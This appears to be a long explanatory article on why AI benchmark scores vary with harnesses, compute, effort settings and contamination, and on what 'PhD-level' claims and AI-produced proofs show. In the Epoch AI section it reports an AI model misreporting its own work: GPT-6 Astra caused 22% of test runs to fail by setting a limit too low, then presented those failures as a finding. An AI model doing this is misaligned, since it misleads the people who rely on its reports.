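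François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this last point. According to The Decoder, he still ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but he allowed general settings that any API customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

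A common interface can still affect models unequally. Discarding private reasoning harms a model that relies on it more than one that writes its reasoning in its replies, as the bare "ACTION1" replies showed. The Standard harness is better for comparing how models perform under the same restrictions, while the adapter is better for measuring what a customer can get from a particular model. When two companies' models use different adapters, a gap between their scores could come from the models or from how each company manages memory.

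ARC Prize has promised to publish both kinds of result with clear labels, but its summary list, *Results*, gives one score per model without naming the harness. In November 2026, the list showed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. A reader who compares these scores with GPT-5.6's 7.8% can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models.

### Harness effects on other tests

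Few harnesses remove as much as ARC-AGI-3's did, but smaller effects are common. Epoch AI found that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. *ProductWebBench* (2026) reports shifts of 8 and 10.5 points for two models on a test of website development.

Developers' own scores tend to be slightly higher than those from public harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified in Anthropic's setup and 77.6% in OpenHands, a popular open-source harness, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). It scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler harness, which is less than a point below its OpenHands score.

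Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured a much larger difference for Claude Opus 4.7. The simplest of three harnesses had the model alternate between thinking and acting. Another divided the work into planning, acting and rating progress. On 86 of GAIA's medium-difficulty questions, with three attempts at each, Opus got 56% right in the simplest harness and 84% in the one that divided the work.

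That 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault in Anthropic's service. It shrinks to 14 points if those attempts count as wrong answers. The simple harness also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. A third harness, which planned before acting, had the same tools as the three-role harness and helped Opus about as much, so the tools could explain much of the gap. Starace had turned reasoning off for every model to save money, so the result may not apply to Opus as people normally use it.

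Better models are sometimes less sensitive to the harness, but not always. On GAIA's easiest questions, again leaving out the faulty attempts, the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for the smallest Claude model and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gap was between 22 and 28 points for all three Claude models, and largest for Opus, but only 6 for GPT-5.5. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of long programming projects, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.3% in one harness and 32.2% in another, while weaker models' scores differed by 3 to 10 points. Most models did worse in the harness that asked for several commands at once, but two of the weaker ones did better.

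### Whether a different harness matters more than another run

Most comparisons of harnesses run each combination of model and harness only once or twice, so they can't easily separate the effect of the harness from chance. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source rival, and repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard SWE-bench problems, switching the harness changed the result on 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as running the same harness again. Switching the model changed the result on 26%.

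No harness was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard problems in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On a larger set of 445 problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models.

Some pairs of model and harness were exceptions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two with one Qwen model on the larger set, apparently because it did not ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. Replies hit the limit in 34 attempts, and 33 of those attempts failed. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard problems, but the two scored less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

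The effect of reasoning can also depend on the harness. Turning reasoning off lowered another Qwen model's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses. Chance may partly explain this, since 11 points is five problems out of 45.

Costs differed more clearly than scores. Each problem the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash solved cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable improvement from the extra spending.

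These results make a published gain of a few points from a harness hard to trust without repeated runs. They don't contradict the ARC-AGI-3 findings, because all three harnesses were finished products that gave the models a workable way to program. The large effects appear when a harness removes something a particular model depends on, such as its earlier reasoning or the end of a long reply.

### The computer the agent works on

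An agent that writes and runs programs also needs memory and processing power. Gian Segato's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a test in which Anthropic varied only these resources, keeping the same Claude model, harness and tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

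Under the strictest limits, the system shut down any task that exceeded the recommended memory, even briefly. This happened in 5.8% of tasks. Tripling the limit reduced that to 2.1% but did not significantly raise the score, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway.

Beyond three times the recommended resources, the score rose faster than the faults fell, because the model could use approaches that had been impossible with less. In one statistics task, some models first installed a large set of standard programs and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and stayed within the limit. Generous limits allow both approaches, but strict ones favor writing the mathematics from scratch.

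The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Five times as much memory raised the model's score by 1.54 points over 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leads below 3 points on tests of this kind unless the evaluators have documented and matched the resources. It has also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because its service responds more slowly when busy, but it has not measured the size of the effect.

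## From a best score to a claim about expert ability

A company makes all of these choices before it publishes a score, often in the model's favor. At the GPT-5 launch, the 88.4% on GPQA Diamond came from GPT-5 pro, while Altman promised a PhD-level expert in anything. It takes four inferences to get from that score to that promise.

| Inference | What it needs | The problem for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
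| From the best configuration to the model | Other configurations do about as well | Quicker and smaller variants shared the name |
| From the model to the product | Customers get the tested model at the tested setting | A router chose the model for them |
| From the exam to expertise in three sciences | The questions represent what scientists do | Every question has four options and a known answer |
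| From three sciences to anything | Skill in science carries over to law, finance and the rest | The test has no questions about them |

The step from model to product failed on launch day, when the router broke down. The other steps fail less visibly.

### The best of several noisy scores

A note on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reads, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." That means OpenAI compared a model's results at different effort levels and published the highest. This makes scores too high on average, as happens when an evaluator tries 20 prompts and keeps the best, even if every run is conducted honestly.

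Suppose a model has eight equally good configurations. Each would average 80% over many measurements, but a single measurement varies around that with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each configuration has a 16% chance of scoring above 82%, so the chance that at least one of the eight does is 1 − 0.84⁸, or 75%. The highest of eight draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the middle, so the highest score will average about 82.8%, which is 2.8 points too high. With two configurations, the overestimate would be 1.1 points, and with twenty it would be 3.7.

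Configurations are seldom equally good. If one is much better than the rest, it would probably score highest without luck, and the error shrinks. For Astra's 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, the error should be small anyway. A single run at that level has a standard error of 1.4 points, but part of that comes from the choice of questions, which is the same at every effort level. The best score from five equally good effort levels would therefore be at most about 1.6 points too high.

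Averaging several runs would reduce this further, and most of the GPQA scores in OpenAI's table appear to be averages. For example, the table lists 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a single run on 198 questions can't produce that score, because 187 correct answers make 94.4% and 188 make 94.9%.

A column of maximum scores can also combine results from settings that nobody can use at the same time. Astra's published ARC-AGI-3 score came from high effort. The page doesn't list the effort levels for its other scores, which may have been different. A customer has to choose a level before seeing the answer.

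In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that several figures had changed within hours. Astra's rate on an internal test of hallucination (making things up) fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. The score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's hardest problems fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact checkpoint (saved version of the model), scaffold and run. It said it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of how the available models perform.

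Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The revisions are weak evidence that OpenAI did this, because the hallucination rate ended up unchanged and two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test went up. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. But noise of a few points is as large as many of the gaps between rival models, and readers of the final page can't tell how many runs OpenAI had to choose from.

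### Different setups in the same row

Readers can be misled when scores in the same row of a benchmark table come from different test conditions. In the ARC-AGI-3 row, OpenAI lists 99.9% for Astra, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra ran in a harness that kept its private reasoning between moves, while the other two ran in ARC Prize's standard harness, which discards it. OpenAI explains in a footnote that Astra's harness changed two settings, but doesn't mention that the older models ran without those changes.

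With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. TNW says the like-for-like comparison is between this score and 7.8%, and admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without explaining the difference. Astra's improvement is very large either way. Opus 5's 30.2% is also a poor guide to what that model can do, since TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia.

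Conditions differed in other rows too, sometimes with little benefit to Astra. On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message asking it to follow each project's conventions and write "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it did not tune the message for the test, and Astra still finished slightly behind Claude Fable 5. The Claude scores on BenchCAD, another test, reflect three changes to that test that Anthropic described in its safety report.

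### Whether companies inflate their scores

Epoch AI tested models from eight developers on GPQA Diamond and found no significant differences between its own results and the scores the companies reported. This is the best evidence that companies report their GPQA Diamond scores honestly.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
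| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large (July 2024) | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company endorsed. Epoch AI found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by taking a majority vote over many attempts. Meta had promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a leaderboard score from a version it never released, but the GPQA score it published was close to Epoch AI's.

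This check could easily have missed a small bias. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a developer's score would have had to be about 4 to 6 points too high for the difference to be statistically significant. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, most by a point or two, which is about what choosing the best of a few runs would produce. But the average difference across all eight was only 0.7 points, far too small to raise a mediocre model's score to a specialist's. The check covers one test and models released up to 2025, so it doesn't show that scores on other tests are equally reliable.

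The numbers behind "PhD-level" claims are therefore mostly sound. The distortion comes from what people take them to mean.

### What a score of 96% still measures

A test is **saturated** when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond is saturated. The six models in OpenAI's September 2026 table scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on it, a range of about seven questions. On Terminal-Bench Science, a newer test in the same table, five of those models scored between 21.4% and 64.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol are less than a point apart on GPQA Diamond but 30 points apart on Terminal-Bench Science.

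Astra's score is also slightly above 95%, which is roughly the highest meaningful score if LabIndex's estimate of how many questions are faulty is right. The estimate may be too high, the model may have made the same mistakes as the question writers, or it may have seen the answer key.

A model can be exposed to a test's answers through **contamination**, in which test questions end up in its training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measured the effect by training small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on text containing different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores on the test rose with the number of copies and with model size.

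A contamination case in July 2026 involved GPQA. A German research consortium had released Soofi S, an open model trained on German and English, and initially advertised a 9.6-point gain on GPQA Diamond over an Nvidia model with the same architecture, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S* (2026). Outsiders then inspected the published training data and found reworded GPQA questions in English and machine-translated German.

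The consortium confirmed this in a revised version of its technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). The consortium had meant to include only the practice portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no practice portion, but the website that hosts it gives the whole test the default label "train", and the consortium's software selected data by label. The consortium removed GPQA from its results and corrected the dataset.

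The model's score on GPQA Diamond had risen from 32.3% to 43.4% during the phase of training that used the contaminated data. The researchers tracking the score saw nothing unusual, because it rose gradually and other scores rose by similar amounts. No one knows how much of the gain came from the leaked questions. The final score was still far below the roughly 70% that OpenAI's recruited PhDs got, so even with the leak the model did not look like an expert. But outsiders caught the error only because the consortium had published its data. The companies that make PhD-level claims generally keep their data private, and a developer watching only its own scores could miss the same mistake.

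Testers can limit contamination by using questions that did not exist when the model was trained. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% on an internal version built from flaws from the previous three months. Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not fully explain the drops.

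Even an uncontaminated score of 96% would show only that the model answers this kind of question well. **Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and it depends on who takes the test. A person's good score on GPQA Diamond is also evidence of other abilities, because hardly anyone learns quantum mechanics without also learning to count, read a graph and notice when a result makes no sense. Language models don't acquire their abilities in that order, and the model that Altman called an expert could miscount the b's in "blueberry".

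### What "PhD-level" would have to mean

Asked at a conference in September 2025 what still stood in the way of AGI, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that competitors described their systems as PhD intelligences and added, "I think that's nonsense." Tangermann, in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*, quotes him as saying that the systems had some capabilities at that level but were not capable in general. He said a chatbot could still make simple mistakes in school mathematics or counting if someone posed a question in a certain way. Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"* quotes him as saying that general intelligence would mean "performing across the board at the PhD level". He thought that was five to ten years away.

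Hassabis had a commercial reason to belittle a rival's claim, and two months later his own company was advertising "PhD-level reasoning" in Gemini 3 Pro. He has also become more optimistic. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'*, citing a Wall Street Journal profile, that by October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years. This is consistent with his earlier objection, since someone who expects AGI around 2028 or 2029 doesn't think it had arrived by 2025.

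His standard is much higher than the one a university sets for a doctorate. A chemist with a PhD usually can't do research in law or immunology, and nobody performs at PhD level in every field. The standard is fair for Altman's claim, because Altman said "anything", but a model could fail it and still equal a specialist in one field.

In Computational Complexity's *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow suggests that the phrase should mean the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in a given field. A model could meet this definition one field at a time. Many doctoral programs already test this ability with an oral exam about papers from a list that students receive in advance.

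Fortnow gave GPT-5 a version of that exam on two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. One paper showed that the algorithm was optimal and the other that it was not. He used the Thinking model, then switched to GPT-5 Pro for a last question about new research directions. He found the answers more technical than he wanted but thought they would probably have passed. He wrote that a good student might work harder to get an intuitive idea of the paper.

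This is one examiner's judgment of one conversation, and Fortnow knew he was questioning a machine. But his exam is closer than GPQA Diamond to what a doctorate involves, and he says which models he used. He also notes that a PhD requires original research, and that he had not managed to get any language model to make real progress on an open question. One reader proposed calling a system PhD-level only if it could write a publishable thesis under direction. Another found GPT-5 as insightful as a good PhD student in any half-hour conversation but unable to keep working on a single problem for months.

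In mathematics, models have since passed the limit Fortnow saw. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. These results are better grounds for comparing a model with a mathematician than any multiple-choice score, but they don't show how well the model does chemistry.

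A similar argument arose in autumn 2026 over the term AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Brockman suggesting that people will one day date AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model", meaning Astra. ARC Prize, which measured Astra's most striking score, declined to call the model AGI. It had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It also points out that its games, unlike much of the real world, have closed-ended goals and no element of chance.

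### When the best score is the right one

Companies can reasonably defend publishing their best scores by saying they want to show what a model can do. **Elicitation** is the effort put into getting a model's best performance on a task, and too little of it makes a model look weaker than it is. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, has pointed out that models that fail with a bare prompt and no tools often succeed in a better setup, as Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) recount in *Frontier Lag*. METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do, found that on some tasks the setup made much more difference than the model version.

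This matters most for safety. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network. A test with a poor harness might produce a reassuringly low score, but an attacker can try many harnesses and needs only one that works. It is therefore appropriate here to count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, although doing so on an exam exaggerates what a model knows. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI also ran Astra on ExploitBench without the safeguards that apply to customers, to find out what the model was capable of.

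A safety researcher and a customer may need different scores from the same test. OpenAI first reported a score of 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer version of ExploitBench, then changed it to 11.5%. It told Forlini that it was considering going back to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The lower score is the right one for a customer, but 11.5% is better for someone worried about what Sol could do if thieves stole it, and even that might be too low.

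So a best score can support a claim that a model can do something in at least one setup. Altman's claim was about what talking to GPT-5 is like for any user, in any area. That depends on the model's typical performance and how often it fails, and a best score doesn't measure either.

### Judging AI from a weak setup

The opposite error is to judge a model, or AI in general, by a poor result from one configuration. A failure shows that the model is unreliable in that configuration, but not that it lacks the ability, since it might have succeeded in another.

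The report on Soofi S contains an extreme example. The researchers first tested the model on a set of mathematics problems with software that ended each answer at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens. This cut off long solutions before they reached a result, and the model scored 9.8%. Anyone who saw only that score would have concluded that Soofi S could hardly do mathematics. When the researchers removed the blank-line rule and allowed 4,096 tokens, the same model scored 79.4%.

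Trying only a small model can mislead in the same way. On ARC Prize's November 2026 leaderboard, Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.7%, although the two Anthropic models appeared about a month apart. The harnesses may have differed, but someone who had tried only Haiku would have little idea what Fable could do. Free users of ChatGPT, who get Luna, are in a similar position.

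Many public verdicts on GPT-5 came from a handful of prompts. Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, describes one such test in Mind Matters' *What Kind of a "PhD-level Expert" Is ChatGPT 5.0?*. He gave the chatbot three prompts and considered all three responses failures:

- He asked about a "new game" called Rotated Tic-Tac-Toe. GPT-5 wrote a long analysis of how turning the grid by 90 or 180 degrees would affect the players, although it changes nothing.
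- He asked whether to borrow $24,000 for a car over one year at 10% or over 20 years at 1%. GPT-5 compared the total interest, which comes to roughly $1,320 and $2,490, and called the one-year loan much better for anyone who could afford the payments. Smith replied that a borrower who took the longer loan and invested the difference would come out ahead at any return above 0.48%.
- He asked for a drawing of a possum with five labeled body parts. Four of the labels were wrong, including a "nose" that pointed to a leg.

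The first two are real failures of judgment, and a financial adviser who gave the loan answer would deserve criticism. The third depends on drawing, which a text exam doesn't test. Smith says he did not pick the worst of many responses, and there is no reason to doubt him. Altman had promised expertise in anything, so one reliable failure on a simple question is enough to refute him.

The test is much weaker evidence for Smith's broader conclusion that GPT-5 has no understanding of how words relate to the real world. He doesn't say which GPT-5 model answered, how long it reasoned or whether he paid for it, and he reports only one response to each prompt. If GPT-5 handled 60% of such prompts, it would still fail three in a row about 6% of the time. Smith also had years of practice in finding questions that chatbots get wrong, so his prompts were far from a random sample.

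Smith and Fortnow reached nearly opposite conclusions about products with the same name. Fortnow chose the slower models and asked about research papers in his own field, while Smith asked trick questions of an unspecified model. To find out whether the models or the questions explain the difference, someone would have to run each of Smith's prompts several times on the models Fortnow used.

### Old models in new research

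Academic studies are more careful than a three-prompt test, but they take longer to appear, and companies replace their models in the meantime. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. They placed the tested models on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. They compared each paper's model with the best one available at the time of testing.

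The median paper used a model about 10 points behind the best. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart. The median gap was growing by around 4 points a year. Some of it came from the models' age, and some from researchers choosing a smaller model, such as GPT-4o mini, when the larger version was already available.

The size of the gap is uncertain because fewer than a fifth of the papers with full text gave the date of their tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the other dates. In the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Authors who record the date may be more careful to choose a current model, but the estimated dates could also have made the overall gap look larger than it was.

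The wording of the papers is a separate problem. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" rather than the models tested. Among studies of reasoning models, 21% of full papers and 2% of abstracts reported whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini with a bare prompt and no tools and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Each step is understandable, but together they remove the details that would have limited the conclusion.

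They also show how small disadvantages could compound. If nine aspects of a setup each independently cut a model's performance by 10%, only 39% (0.9⁹) would remain. They call independence a simplification, since a strong setting in one aspect can make up for a weak one in another. They did not rerun any of the studies with better models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change.

Medicine has the most detailed figures. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026. For the half that named a model whose release could be dated, they measured how long before publication the newest of those models had been released. The average gap rose from about four months to eighteen. It would have reached almost three years if researchers had kept using the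 same mix of models as in 2023, so researchers were switching to newer models, but too slowly to stop the gap from growing.

Randomized trials, which doctors normally trust most, used some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for preprints (papers that appear before peer review). Half of the trials that named a model did not give its version.

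Trials seem to lag behind other kinds of study mainly because of the models researchers choose, rather than because trials take longer. Of the 58 trials that named a datable model, 36 had used a model family that its developer no longer updated. The other 22 were no further behind than other kinds of study, though that is a small sample. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through.

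Part of this lag may come from how the researchers dated the models. They grouped papers that named ChatGPT with those that named GPT-3.5, and these 2,070 records had a median lag of two years. But a 2025 paper that mentions only ChatGPT could have tested a model much newer than GPT-3.5, in which case the incomplete description would make the study look more outdated than it was.

A smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), found a similar difference between types of publication. Among 40 hand-picked records, the newest model named was a median of 395 days old in journal articles and 56 days old in preprints. But three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 used models that were 15 to 24 months old. Only 7 of the 40 records identified a dated snapshot or something equally precise.

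How much it matters that a study tested an older model depends on the task. Astra came out in September 2026, two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, which is less time than most journals take to review a paper. Astra scored only 1.4 points higher than Sol on GPQA Diamond, so a study of Sol's exam performance would still have been accurate in the autumn. On Terminal-Bench Science, however, OpenAI's best score rose from 22.4% to 64.6% in those two months.

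## How models do at expert work and with ordinary users

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved theorems that most people with a PhD in mathematics could not have proved. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents the result, which implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. By 19 October, the proof existed in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

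Soon afterwards, OpenAI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof is 1,147 pages long (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). In November, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI assistance, and on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP.

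### What people contributed to VP ≠ VNP

VP ≠ VNP is about how many steps some calculations need. A 2 × 2 table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below them has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 table, both formulas have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms written in full. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

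An internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean code. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours after Anthropic, with about 440,000 lines of Lean, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Because two companies' systems reached the same theorem by partly different routes, the result is hard to attribute to one lucky run.

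People had still chosen the problem and stated it precisely 47 years earlier, and they had built much of the theory that such proofs rely on. The outside experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

Companies also decide which results to announce, so readers can't tell from the successes how often the models fail. In August, the news site that carried 张's article ran a headline about Anthropic failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But picking out successful proofs is as reasonable as picking out computer programs that pass their tests. A system with a 1% chance of writing a correct proof has a 99.3% chance of writing at least one in 500 independent attempts, and Lean would identify it. A mathematician who asked the same system only once, however, would have a 99% chance of getting a wrong proof.

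### Ten research problems in 24 hours

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. Anyone could take part in the first round, in February 2026, and the organizers did not check how participants got their answers. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems it had submitted "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment".

The organizers ran the second round themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. They gave four systems ten problems from ten areas of mathematics. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists then refereed the answers, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written it. They passed a proof if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections.

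In the math test described in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five, depending on how strictly one counts borderline cases. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven using the same ChatGPT model, which could consult other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. A difference of two problems out of ten is small and could be due to chance, and the extra help was expensive.

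Nature reported that the models had not matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians, but no mathematician took the same test. Each contributor had solved a problem in their own field with no 24-hour limit, and few people could solve six problems from ten different fields in a day. The score also doesn't measure how much mathematical research AI can do, because of how the organizers chose the problems. They tried candidate problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit and kept ten that none of those models solved, which made the test harder than a random sample of problems. But they accepted only problems with a known proof of eight pages or less, which excluded most long projects.

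The referees noted that systems often wrote out the routine parts of a proof in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest step, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the result. Several solutions to one problem copied phrases and even labels, without citation, from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had contributed the problem. But one system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees.

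The third round, in October, included newer models. GPT-6 Astra got seven problems right and ProofCouncil nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A system built on Claude Opus 5.5 got three and declined to answer five, and an open-weight system got none. The new rules gave zero for a blank answer but could take points off for a wrong proof, so declining was sensible. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, advises against pooling the rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. For the same reason, the rise from four or five correct answers to seven doesn't measure how much OpenAI's models improved between June and October.

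First Proof tests only whether a system can prove a statement that someone else has chosen. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing that ability.

### Epoch AI's own work

Most professional work has no equivalent of Lean, so Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by hand. Its October 2026 study had 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each of six models got a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each had one attempt and no human help.

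The graders checked each piece of work against a rubric listing the requirements an employee's version would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a study, published on 17 November, that included newer models. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level that Epoch AI expects of a contractor when they analyzed a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

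A model can average 82% and still fail every task, because a single serious mistake can make a report unusable. Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently. It would meet all 20 only 2% of the time. With a 97% chance for each requirement, it would still meet all 20 only 54% of the time. If real tasks work at all like this, models could improve for a long time without completing any of them, then start completing many within a few months.

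Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so the researchers removed chart-making from the October study, and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

The mistakes were often errors of judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

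That last failure makes repeated attempts less useful. If a model writes 500 reports but can't sort the better ones from the worse, someone still has to read them all.

One limit of the study is that its tasks come from a single organization, with its own house style and subjects. With only 11 tasks, as in the October study, raising the score on one task from zero to full marks would raise a model's average by nine points, about half the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Allowing a single attempt was also stricter than normal working conditions, where an employee can usually show someone a draft. The model might have produced much better work if a researcher had given it feedback on its first draft, though this would have taken the researcher's time.

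### Other tests of professional work and research

The same two models rank differently on GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers valuable fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. The best model scored only 12% at the beginning of November (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month, although it did badly at software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Because GDPx has 206 tasks, its average depends less on any one of them, but the tasks also involve different kinds of work from Epoch AI's. A customer who needs charts and research reports may reasonably choose a different model from someone who needs help with chip design.

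A single index can hide such differences. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Astra's lead came largely from mathematics, where it set a record of 170.

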